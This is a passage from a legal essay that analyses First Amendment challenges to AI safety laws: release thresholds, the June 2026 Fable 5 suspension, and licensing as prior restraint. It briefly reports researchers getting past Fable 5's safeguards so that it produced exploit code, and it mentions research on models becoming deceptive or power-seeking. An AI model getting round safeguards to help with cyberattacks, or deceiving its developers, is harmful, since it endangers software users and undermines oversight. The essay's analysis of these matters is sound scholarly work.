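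An incomplete law can still fail if the distinction it draws has nothing to do with its purpose. A developer would cite *City of Cincinnati v. Discovery Network* (1993). To make its sidewalks safer and more attractive, Cincinnati ordered two companies to remove 62 newsracks holding free commercial publications, but left between 1,500 and 2,000 racks of ordinary newspapers in place. The Court struck down the policy because the commercial racks were no more unsightly or hazardous than the newspaper racks. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), it explained that exemptions can reveal an attempt to favour one side of a debate, or can make the government's stated reason harder to believe.

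The computing-power threshold is more like the Los Angeles ban. The number of operations used in training correlates with what a model can do, and the threshold applies regardless of anyone's opinions. A legislature that starts with the largest models is starting where new dangers are likely to appear first, whereas Cincinnati could not justify its choice of newsracks that way.

That defence depends on facts that change every year. In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), about rent control in Washington after the First World War, the Court held that a law justified by an emergency could lose its justification when the emergency ended. By analogy, a developer suing in 2029 might show that most models able to help with a cyberattack were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that the law burdens a few large companies while doing little about the danger, which would put California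 in a position similar to Cincinnati's. The challenge could fail, since the largest models might still be the most dangerous individually, but the state would need new evidence to defend the law.

Regular updating is therefore part of the constitutional defence. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that any fixed threshold will become obsolete and that legislators should be able to replace it quickly. SB 53 only partly provides for this. An earlier version let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but late amendments removed that power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Department of Technology must instead send recommendations to the legislature, the first by 1 January 2027. If it recommends a change for several years in a row and the legislature does nothing, a challenger will be able to cite the state's own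 experts against the definition.

A company that argues the law covers too few models risks a broader law that would still apply to it, since the usual remedy is to cover more models.

### Whether the revenue line helps

The revenue threshold reduces the burden on speech but has little connection to what a model can do, which is the opposite of the computing threshold's problem. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that meet both thresholds. California raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was pending. A small company or university that trains a very large model has only the basic reporting duties.

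Limiting coverage this way helps the state on O'Brien's fourth condition. The full set of duties does not delay the speech of exempt developers, and the developers that remain covered can best afford to comply. The legislature also wrote in the statute that it aimed to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Anthropic likewise argued, in its letter supporting the bill, that smaller companies were less likely to build powerful models.

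However, the state's own experts gave challengers a good deal to quote. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) starts from the principle that obligations should be proportionate to risk. It advises against thresholds based on company size because small organisations, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and possibly dangerous models, and because such thresholds can cover a huge company from another industry that is only trying out AI. It suggests that training computation might be the "most attractive option", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). SB 53 avoids most of the overbreadth by combining computing and revenue thresholds, so a supermarket chain with billions in sales has no obligations unless it trains a frontier model. But the revenue threshold still misses a laboratory that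 has raised several billion dollars from investors and sells nothing, whatever its model can do.

In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then require more legislation. A developer would argue that this concedes the revenue threshold leaves danger unregulated. The state would argue that it shows the omission was a deliberate first step, which is the stronger reading after *Taxpayers for Vincent* and *TikTok*.

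A line based on revenue also treats some speakers differently from others. The Court allowed a similar distinction in the *Turner* litigation, where the must-carry rules exempted the smallest cable systems and did not reach cable's wireless competitors. Justice Kennedy accepted the difference in treatment because cable operators had a special power through their control of the wire into the home. California would have to identify something comparable about large developers. It could point to their capacity to pay for testing and to the number of people who use their models, which makes any failure more serious. Revenue is a fair proxy for both. A developer could still invoke the separate rule in *Minneapolis Star* (1983) against singling out a few speakers for a special burden.

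On balance, the revenue threshold probably helps the law under intermediate scrutiny, which mainly concerns whether the law burdens too much speech. It would do more harm under strict scrutiny, where courts commonly treat a large exemption as a sign that the government's interest is not compelling.

### The wider criteria in federal drafts

The federal proposals of 2026 all keep a computing threshold but vary the financial one. The Great American AI Act, the draft that would suspend some state laws for three years, uses 10^26 operations but counts a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeds $50 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws have no such minimum for their basic duties. The federal minimum would exempt the smallest developers even from incident reports, which take little work to file and are among the few ways the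 government would learn of trouble at a small laboratory.

In July 2026 the draft's two sponsors turned part of it into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add spending on AI to the criteria and measure both spending and revenue over the preceding three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, would have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit of whether it followed the plan. For a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, licensed outside reviewers would also judge whether the plan is adequate.

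Spending is a better measure than revenue for this purpose because developers use it to make their models more capable. The tiers also place heavier duties on companies that can bear them, which should count in the bill's favor under *Ward*. But the bill requires a company to meet both thresholds, so a laboratory with rich investors and no sales would still escape.

A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would close that gap, and the company has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A company without sales can therefore be covered through its research budget, while a large firm from another industry that is experimenting with AI is left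 out because only AI revenue counts. Of all the proposals, this one has the financial criterion that best fits the danger, though it too would miss a developer that copies an expensive model cheaply.

The FRONTIER Act requires a Commerce Department official to review its thresholds at least every two years, taking account of gains in algorithms and hardware. The official must set them to include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude those whose activities do not, which is close to a tailoring test. But the official may only raise the thresholds. Cheaper computing will let more companies afford a 10^26 run, which may be a reason to raise the computing threshold and spare ordinary developers. Better algorithms will let companies reach the same ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. If the second effect is the more dangerous, the official could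 only report it, and Congress would have to amend the law.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It also lets the regulator consider other signs, such as test results, the size of the training data or the number of business users. A panel of scientists can alert the regulator to a dangerous model that meets none of the numerical thresholds. This approach addresses Newsom's concern about small, specialized models better than any American law does. An American version would have to limit the official to stated evidence of dangerous ability, because otherwise he could single out developers whose models he disliked.

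## Other ways to speak when a model is delayed or withheld

When a law keeps a frontier model from the public, its developer can still publish papers about it, and people who wanted to use it can turn to other models. These substitutes matter under *Ward*, which requires a limit on the time, place or manner of speech to leave open ample alternative channels of communication. Two cases about lawn signs show when a substitute is inadequate.

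### Two towns that banned signs

In 1974 the township of Willingboro, New Jersey, banned "For Sale" and "Sold" signs outside most homes. Its white population had fallen by almost 2,000 in three years, and officials believed the signs were frightening white owners into selling. In *Linmark Associates, Inc. v. Township of Willingboro* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban without a dissent. Justice Marshall noted that owners could still advertise in newspapers or list their homes with agents, but called these options "far from satisfactory". They cost more, gave the seller less control, and were less likely to reach people who were not already looking for a house. Estate agents had told the council that 30 to 35 per cent of their buyers came to them after seeing a sign. One agent estimated that a house took twice as long to sell without a sign.

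Several of the township's own witnesses testified that sales had not declined since the ban took effect, and two agents said their business had grown by 25 per cent. An alternative can therefore be unsatisfactory even if most people manage with it. But Marshall wrote only that there were "serious questions" about the alternatives, and his main objection was that the township had banned particular signs because it feared how readers would react to them.

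Other ways to speak mattered more in the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994). Ladue, a suburb of St Louis, banned almost all signs at private homes to prevent clutter. In December 1990 Margaret Gilleo put up a lawn sign opposing war in the Persian Gulf, and later taped a sheet of paper reading "For Peace in the Gulf" in an upstairs window. The city argued that she could instead hand out flyers, write letters, make telephone calls, put a sticker on her car or speak at meetings. The justices assumed that the ban was content-neutral but still struck it down unanimously.

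In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo*, the Court gave three reasons why the city's suggested alternatives were inadequate. A sign at home shows passers-by who is speaking, so a call for peace on a retired general's lawn carries a different message from the same words in a child's bedroom window. Such a sign is also unusually cheap, which matters most to people with little money or limited mobility. And Gilleo wanted to reach her neighbours, which she could not have done nearly as well in any other way. Ladue's lawyer pointed out that the ordinance still allowed flags with writing on them, but the Court gave no weight to the possibility of using another medium in an unconventional way.

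Under these decisions, a substitute is inadequate if it costs much more, misses much of the audience or changes the message. The U.S. Supreme Court was especially concerned about laws that close off a whole medium, citing its earlier rulings against bans on pamphlets, door-to-door leafleting and live entertainment. It had upheld Los Angeles's ban on posting signs on utility poles partly because such signs were not a "uniquely valuable or important" way to communicate.

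Two footnotes in *Ladue* would help a state that regulates AI companies. In one, the Court observed that losing a cheap medium is more likely to silence individuals than businesses, because businesses profit from communicating and will pay for another way to reach people. In the other, it left open whether a rule short of a ban would have survived.

### Whether a conduct rule must leave alternatives

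A state would first argue that a court need not consider whether other ways to speak exist, because the *O'Brien* test does not require them. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court recognized that closing the app would cut users off from a distinct medium of expression, but it upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny without asking whether other apps were adequate replacements.

A developer would reply that the Court treated the O'Brien and Ward tests as nearly identical in *Clark*, so a state should not escape Ward's requirement of alternative channels by calling its law a regulation of conduct. It could also cite *Ladue*, where the Court said in a footnote that it would examine alternatives even for a law justified by "secondary effects", such as the zoning of adult cinemas. The developer could also point to *Linmark*, where Justice Marshall cited Justice Harlan's solitary concurrence in *O'Brien*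 when he wrote that the alternatives would reach fewer people. The citation gives Harlan's concern some standing in later law but does not add a fifth condition to the O'Brien test.

*TikTok* is the most recent of these decisions and the closest on its facts, so a court that treats a release bar as a rule about conduct will probably not require alternative channels as a separate condition. Substitutes would still matter under O'Brien's fourth condition, because a restriction burdens less speech when people have good replacements. The developer would probably have to prove that its substitutes are inadequate, as the Supreme Court required in *Ward*.

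### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the federal government forced a leading AI model offline, and the public had to use the alternatives that remained. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. A small group of security partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

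The directive was a Commerce Department letter that required one company, Anthropic, to obtain a licence under export-control regulations. It was not a safety statute, nor was it a presidential executive order, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called it one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the export-control regulations cover a person who only sends prompts to a model and reads the replies. No legislature had defined the danger or said what Anthropic had to do to remove it. A court reviewing the directive would face questions about export law that a challenge to SB 53 would not raise, so the episode is useful here mainly for its facts about substitutes.

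The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and reported that its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities.

Americans lost access to Fable 5 because of how Anthropic complied with the directive, which did not forbid them to use it. The government could therefore argue that the company was responsible for their loss of access. In a lawsuit quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, an American customer alleges that Anthropic acted "under threat of enforcement consequences". The reasoning in *TikTok* favours the customer, because the Supreme Court assessed the law in that case by its practical effect, even though a sale could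 in theory have kept the app available.

Everyone who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, and those of its competitors. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, on 26 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, 19 days after it stopped.

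When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a classifier, an automated filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also stops harmless coding requests more often than before and passes them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users complained of censored answers to basic biology questions.

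### Users: a tool or a channel

EFF argues that freedom of expression "requires access to these tools" and that depriving people of the best AI threatens their rights. Combined with *Ladue*, this is an argument that a uniquely capable model has no substitute. Someone who needs an accurate translation of a difficult text may get a much worse result from a weaker model, just as Gilleo would have reached fewer neighbours with a bumper sticker.

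Lawfare's description of AI models as tools for composing, transmitting or refining expression supports the opposite conclusion, because withholding a model leaves open the channels that carry a speaker's words to an audience. A novelist who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could still write by herself or with another model, publish in the same places and reach the same readers. Her readers would seldom know which model had helped her, so changing models would not alter her message as moving Gilleo's sign would have altered Gilleo's.

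Taking away a tool can burden speech even when it leaves every channel open, so the argument that a tool is not a channel is sound only up to a point. A state that confiscated printing presses could make the same argument, since newsagents would still be open. In *Minneapolis Star*, the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink, although the tax did not forbid anyone to print. How much the loss of a tool burdens speech depends largely on what other tools people have.

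People had other good ways to speak in June 2026. Fable 5 had been available for three days, and people could still do nearly all the writing they had done with AI before then. Anthropic uses Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 blocks a request, which suggests that the company considers the older model adequate for at least some of the same work. Someone who wants to read a particular model's answers loses more, because another model may answer differently. But that is a listener's claim, and it depends on whether the First Amendment covers the answers at all.

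The most detailed customer complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. It sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact". The claims listed in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) rest on statutes about export control, emergency powers and administrative procedure. Legion may well have suffered real harm by losing ground to competitors, but the cost that mattered in *Linmark* was the cost of communicating, and lawyers could still write and file their briefs.

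According to the law firm Steptoe, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos objected that the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders". This may be the suspension's most serious harm, but repairing a company's software is mostly not expression, so the harm falls outside the alternative-channels requirement.

Either side can weaken its own case when it compares a model with others. A government that calls a model uniquely dangerous will find it harder to argue that users have equivalent alternatives. A developer that says other models can do the same things, as Anthropic did, strengthens its argument that the order accomplished little but weakens its argument that users lost something irreplaceable. EFF's article has this problem because it says both that competitors are closing the gap with Anthropic's models and that the order deprived the public of the best AI.

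A state can avoid this problem by comparing models task by task. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Even if that is true, it may write essays no better than its rivals. A state that withholds a model because of its hacking ability could concede that the ability is unique and show that other models are comparable at writing, translating and answering questions. To rebut this, a challenger would need evidence like the estate agents' figures in *Linmark*, for example that only the withheld model could translate reliably from a certain language.

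### Developers: papers, older models and hosted access

A developer usually has more ways to communicate than its users do. It can publish papers and test results, speak to legislators and keep offering its older models. Anthropic announced that it disagreed with the directive the day it received it, and later published a long defence of its safeguards. A bar on release hardly limits a developer that wants to say that its technology is impressive or that the government is wrong.

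These substitutes are weaker if the developer's expression lies in the editorial choices built into the model, which Barthold emphasizes. A paper describing those choices is a poor substitute for the model, just as an essay about a film is a poor substitute for the film. However, a developer's older models usually reflect many of the same choices. A company that trained both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to be cautious about weapons and candid about politics could still convey that approach through Opus 4.8 if Fable 5 were delayed or withheld.

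Hosted access, in which users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers, is a good substitute for a company that planned to sell access anyway. A release bar with an exception for safeguarded access would leave that company with nearly the same audience. Hosted access is a much worse substitute for a developer that believes in giving models away. If that developer publishes weights partly to show its commitment to open science, offering the same model through accounts it can close conveys nearly the opposite message. *Ladue* helps the developer most on this point, because the place where Gilleo displayed her sign was part of what the sign meant.

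### Researchers and open weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model privately, alter it, inspect its internal calculations and keep it indefinitely. Hosted access provides little of this. Anthropic, for example, required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could detect misuse, and it decides which requests the model will answer. In *Linmark*, the loss of control was one reason an estate agent was a poor substitute for a sign.

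Hosted access can also end suddenly. The Next Web reported that the directive cut off the UK AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the two Anthropic models. If the institute had been running its own copy of an open-weight model, no letter to the developer could have stopped the work. Export law may also treat published weights differently. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). But the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, even Anthropic could plausibly invoke that exemption. A developer whose weights thousands of people had downloaded would have a better claim to it.

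How well other models can replace a withheld one depends on what the researcher is studying. A researcher who wants to know how language models store facts can probably use an older open-weight model, especially if the best open-weight models trail the leading models by only a few months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025. But a researcher checking whether a developer has understated the dangers of a particular model needs that model. The developer could let her examine it on its own premises, but it would then be choosing who could scrutinize it. A statute could reduce this problem by requiring developers to give qualified independent researchers secure access to withheld weights.

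A state would point out that the researcher can still publish anything she learns, and it would cite *Zemel*, the Cuba travel case, to argue that the First Amendment protects gathering information less than it protects speech. That is a strong answer to her claim, but it is less persuasive against a developer that wants to publish weights, because the state would be stopping the publication itself.

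### A month, an indefinite hold and a permanent exclusion

A safety law could keep a model from the public for a fixed period, until a risk subsides, or permanently if it sets a condition that open weights cannot meet. The table shows what other ways to speak each rule would leave the people it affects.

| Rule | Developer | User | Researcher who needs weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day delay | Can publish everything except the model | Works with existing models for a month | Starts a month later |
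| Indefinite hold | Can describe the model but cannot offer it | Has older models, and rival ones unless the rule also stops those | Can study older open-weight models |
| Condition that open weights can never meet | Can offer hosted access only | Uses the model on the company's terms | Sees a covered model's weights only if the developer allows it |

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 also uses a 30-day period. It invites developers to submit models for government testing 30 days before release. The order bars mandatory licensing, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, so a compulsory wait would need a new law and would raise the separate question of when government may require a licence to speak.

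Whether a month's delay leaves people adequate alternatives depends on how urgent their message is. Gilleo put up her first sign on 8 December 1990, and the bombing of Iraq began on 17 January 1991. A 30-day wait would have taken up three-quarters of the 40 days in which she could use the sign to oppose starting the war. A general-purpose model is rarely tied to one event, and people can use it for the same things a month later. A mandatory delay could also overlap with tests that would happen anyway, such as those Anthropic and the government ran on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. A court would probably find the alternatives ample.

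The 19-day suspension was shorter than that, but nobody knew on 12 June that it would be. Anthropic's customers faced an open-ended hold with no published condition for ending it. People who expect a short interruption can wait, but those facing an indefinite one have to rebuild their work around another model. A court may have to rule before a suspension ends, without knowing how long it will last, so a state would be wise to set a date for reconsidering any hold.

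Over a longer period, the quality of the substitutes depends on how many developers the rule covers. The June directive applied to one company, so users' alternatives would have kept improving as its rivals developed better models. A statutory release bar applies to every large developer, so if the leading models all posed the same unreasonable risk, the public would have only weaker ones. Anthropic similarly warned that applying the government's standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". An order against a single company is therefore easier to defend on alternative channels, but it invites the suspicion that the government is punishing a critic, which EFF voiced about the June directive.

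A rule that no open-weight developer can satisfy is the hardest of the three to defend. Lawfare acknowledged that a developer who released a model's weights openly probably could not meet SB 1047's precautions. But as Lawfare described the bill, it required those precautions only when the developer could not certify that the model was reasonably safe, so the developer of a harmless model could still publish it. A statute that required every frontier developer to be able to verify each user's identity, or to disable every copy of its model, would end open release for all the models it covered, however safe they were. SB 1047's shutdown duty avoided this by applying only to copies that the developer controlled.

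The state would argue that its rule left the medium open because anyone could still publish weights for models below the computing threshold, while a developer would argue that the rule closed the medium entirely for frontier models. The Supreme Court has not said how broadly to define a medium, but it defined the term fairly narrowly in the sign cases. In *Ladue* it treated signs at people's homes as a separate medium, even though residents could carry signs in the street. A court that followed this approach might well treat the open release of frontier models as a separate medium too, and would then ask why the state had shut out safe frontier models.

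A drafter could avoid most of this difficulty by making the ban depend on evidence about the particular model and lifting it once models with the same dangerous abilities are free to download. The state would then block the release of weights only while doing so could still prevent public access to a dangerous ability. The exclusion for publicly available information in SB 53 and its counterparts rests on a similar idea.

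## Review before release as a licence to speak

A month's delay probably leaves people enough other ways to communicate, but it raises a separate problem if it ends only when an official consents. A government order or licensing rule that stops expression before it happens is a prior restraint, which American courts distrust more than punishment afterwards, such as a fine or a libel judgment. In prior-restraint cases, courts consider who decides, by what standard and how fast, which the O'Brien and Ward tests do not require. A safety review that passes those tests could therefore still fail because of its procedure.

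### A newspaper closed as a nuisance

The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let a judge shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In the autumn of 1927 Jay Near and a partner published nine issues of a Minneapolis weekly, the *Saturday Press*. It accused the police chief and other officials of ignoring a gangster who ran gambling and bootlegging in the city, and much of its content was antisemitic abuse. The county attorney sued, and a court permanently barred the two men from publishing such a newspaper.

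The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called the arrangement "of the essence of censorship", because a publisher had to satisfy a judge before publishing again. The officials could sue Near for libel over what he had already printed, but the state could not stop the next issue because of the earlier ones. Hughes allowed for a few exceptions. In wartime, for example, the government could prevent a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships.

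A state might compare a model that explains how to make a nerve agent to a newspaper that prints those dates, but the exception is narrow. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Court let newspapers go on publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case to require that publication "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" before a court may forbid it. The quoted words are from a concurrence by Justice Potter Stewart that only one colleague joined, though later courts have often relied on them. Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that forecasts about AI could meet this standard. They apply the standard to bans on publishing particular information, which they call classic prior restraints, and treat licensing schemes as a separate category with its own rules.

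### The Maryland film censors

Those rules come mostly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required exhibitors to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it, though the state conceded that the board would have licensed it. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction because an exhibitor whose film the board rejected had to start the lawsuit himself, and the courts had no deadline for deciding it. In the only reported case that showed how long this took, a distributor had needed six months to win.

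Justice William Brennan reasoned that a censor's "business is to censor", so he may value free expression less than a judge would. An exhibitor will also often give up rather than sue over a single film. Brennan held that a licensing system of this kind needs three safeguards:

1. the censor must go to court and prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film;
2. the censor must either issue the licence or go to court within a brief period that the law specifies, and any restraint before the judge rules may only preserve the status quo;
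3. the judge must decide promptly.

Later cases gave some idea of what counts as brief. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968) the Court rejected a Chicago ordinance that let the city take 50 to 57 days before going to court. In 1971 the Court read deadlines into a federal law on the seizure of obscene imports, giving the government 14 days to start a case and the trial court 60 days to finish it.

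### A mayor's permission for newsracks

Brennan's safeguards concern the time a decision takes and who has to sue, while *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned the standard an official applies. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, required a yearly permit from the mayor for each newsrack on a public pavement. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, but the ordinance did not limit what those reasons could be. He could also attach "such other terms and conditions deemed necessary and reasonable by the Mayor". The newspaper challenged the ordinance without applying for a permit.

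The Court ruled for the newspaper by four votes to three. Brennan wrote that a publisher that needs an official's goodwill every year may soften its coverage of him, and that no court would ever see evidence of the change. The law's text, a binding interpretation of it or a well-established practice must limit the mayor's discretion, and a city's promise that he will be fair is not enough.

Brennan added a condition that matters a great deal for AI. A speaker may bring such a challenge only if the licence has a "close enough nexus to expression", or to conduct commonly associated with it, to create a real threat of censorship. A building permit normally lacks that nexus, even when a newspaper needs one. The three dissenters would have confined the rule to licences for activities that the First Amendment itself protects.

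A government that licensed AI models would compare the licence to a building permit, since models also write software and design proteins. A developer would answer that a chatbot is mainly used to produce text, which makes it more like a newsrack than a building, and that the developer must return to the same agency with every major model, as the newspaper had to return to the mayor. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has already suspected the government of using its power over models to punish a critic. The developer has the stronger argument when the licence covers a general-purpose chatbot, but the government's argument would be stronger for a narrow tool that finds flaws in software.

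### Permits in Dallas and Chicago

In *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1990) the Supreme Court considered a licence that only sexually oriented businesses needed, though it depended on neutral matters such as fire safety and zoning. The chief of police had 30 days to decide, but he could not approve a licence until the health, fire and building departments had passed the premises, and those departments had no deadline. Six justices found the licensing scheme invalid for that reason, but they disagreed about how much of *Freedman* applied. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor and two colleagues required a deadline and prompt access to a court, but would not make the city start the lawsuit. They reasoned that Dallas was not judging the content of particular films or books, and that a business whose survival is at stake has more reason to sue than an exhibitor with one film. Justice Brennan and two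 others would have required all three safeguards.

The Court moved further from *Freedman* in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for any park event with more than 50 people or amplified sound. A group that wanted marijuana legalised challenged the rule after receiving some permits and being refused others. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the *Freedman* safeguards did not apply to a content-neutral permit for using a public park. Picnickers and footballers had to apply as well as protesters, and none of the 13 grounds for refusal concerned what a speaker might say. Such a permit still needs "adequate standards to guide the official's decision" and effective review by a court. Chicago met both conditions. Its officials had 14 days to decide, which they could extend once by another 14, and they had to explain a refusal in writing.

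If *Freedman* governs a safety review, the agency has to sue and prove its case, whereas under *Thomas* the developer has to sue and will lose if the agency reasonably applied a clear and neutral standard.

### When software needed a licence

Courts have applied these cases to software a few times, with mixed results. In the 1990s the federal government required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get an export licence before he could post the source code of his encryption program online. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999. It found that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that an application could wait indefinitely once they referred it to the President, and that no court could review a refusal. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding, but it accurately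 describes the defects a drafter should avoid.

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, challenged a similar rule that required federal approval before it could post files for printing guns. In 2015 a trial judge refused to suspend the rule, finding that it was content-neutral and probably constitutional. The appeals court left his decision in place without deciding the First Amendment question. One judge dissented, calling the rule a prior restraint.

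Mark and Scher also rely on *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), which upheld a duty to register with the government before selling a program that told customers when to trade. The appeals court reasoned that customers were supposed to obey the program's signals mechanically, as a machine obeys an instruction. Like *Corley*, the DVD case, *Vartuli* helps a government more when it regulates software agents than when it regulates chatbots.

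### Mark and Scher's case for approval

Mark and Scher argue that a full approval system for AI could survive a First Amendment challenge. They base it on three existing regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs after staged trials, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls the construction and operation of reactors. An AI agency could similarly require developers to get its consent before training a model, publishing its weights or selling access to it. Mark and Scher accept that this would be a licensing scheme, which would ordinarily need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a requirement that the government justify any refusal.

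The last of these requirements fits badly with their examples. A drug company has to prove to the regulator that its drug is safe. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. Under *Freedman*, an AI agency would have to prove that a model was dangerous, and the developer could release the model if the tests were inconclusive. For abilities that are hard to measure, the choice between these two rules could decide most cases.

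Mark and Scher rely on *Thomas* to get around this problem, because content-neutral review does not need the *Freedman* safeguards. They argue that safety tests check for dangerous conduct, such as a model seeking power or deceiving its developer, and for abilities that criminals could misuse. They contrast these tests with DeepSeek R1's response when asked to criticise the Chinese Communist Party, which is to suggest talking about something else. They consider that censorship, but see preventing a model from giving instructions for a biological weapon as closer to a ban on conduct.

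They also present the case against their own argument. Current language models produce almost nothing but text, which a person reads or a computer turns into an action, so requiring a model to pass a test limits its text. Training also has unintended effects. They cite research in which a model trained to write insecure code became malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects, and evidence that safety training can worsen some political biases. Retraining a model to satisfy an agency might therefore change its answers on politics too, even if the agency had asked only about weapons.

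Mark and Scher reply that the tests are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, and that a better understanding of training could reduce the side effects. This adequately answers the concern about side effects, because an agency that tests only for weapons has no stake in a model's politics, and a developer can measure and correct political drift. It does not answer the objection that testing text means judging its content. Mark and Scher concede that instructions for a biological weapon would still be speech and that tests for biological threats will probably require filtering text by content.

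The concession matters because of *Thomas*. If an examiner refuses consent because a model explained how to spread a pathogen, the refusal is based on what the model wrote, which none of Chicago's 13 grounds for refusing a park permit allowed. Refusing because an AI agent broke into a simulated network is much closer to refusing a park permit because an event would endanger the public. The same review could therefore come under *Freedman* for weapons advice and under *Thomas* for autonomous hacking.

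If a court treated the review as content-based, Mark and Scher would defend it under strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder*, where the Supreme Court accepted the fight against terrorism as an urgent objective without requiring proof that either terrorist group in the case planned an imminent attack on the United States. They suggest using the developers' own safety policies as templates, so that the review covers only the gravest risks. They thought biological weapons fit *Holder* well. But they feared that some judges would find the loss of control over a model too abstract, though the break-ins of 2026 have since made that risk much less abstract.

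Even if the agency satisfied strict scrutiny, it would still have to comply with *Freedman*. Maryland could lawfully ban obscene films, but the Supreme Court still struck down its film licensing system. Since a drafter cannot know which line of cases a court will follow, including all the safeguards from the start is sensible.

### Four ways to arrange a review

The table grades four designs for controlling a model's release by how vulnerable each is to a prior restraint challenge.

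| Design | If the government does nothing | Who must go to court | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests and decides | The developer may release the model | The government, usually to seek a penalty | Low |
| The developer files a report and may proceed | The developer may release the model once it has filed | The government, over a missing or false report | Low, if the agency cannot reject the report |
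| Release waits for an agency's consent | The model stays unreleased, unless the law sets a deadline | The developer | High if the agency judges answers, moderate if it judges neutral facts |
| The agency must win in court to stop a release | The developer may release the model | The government | Moderate |

SB 1047's release bar would have left the decision to the developer. The threat of a penalty would have made developers cautious, but the Supreme Court distinguishes such a threat from a prior restraint. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), it upheld the seizure of a pornography dealer's entire business after an obscenity conviction. The seizure punished past crimes and did not require him to get approval for future speech.

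A duty to file a report can still violate the First Amendment. In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Court struck down an Ohio village's rule that anyone promoting a cause from door to door must first get a permit, though the permit was free and the mayor issued it routinely. The rule forced people to give up their anonymity and prevented neighbours from canvassing spontaneously. Neither objection applies to a company that spends months training a model. The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois will require from 2027 should therefore survive, as long as the agencies only collect them.

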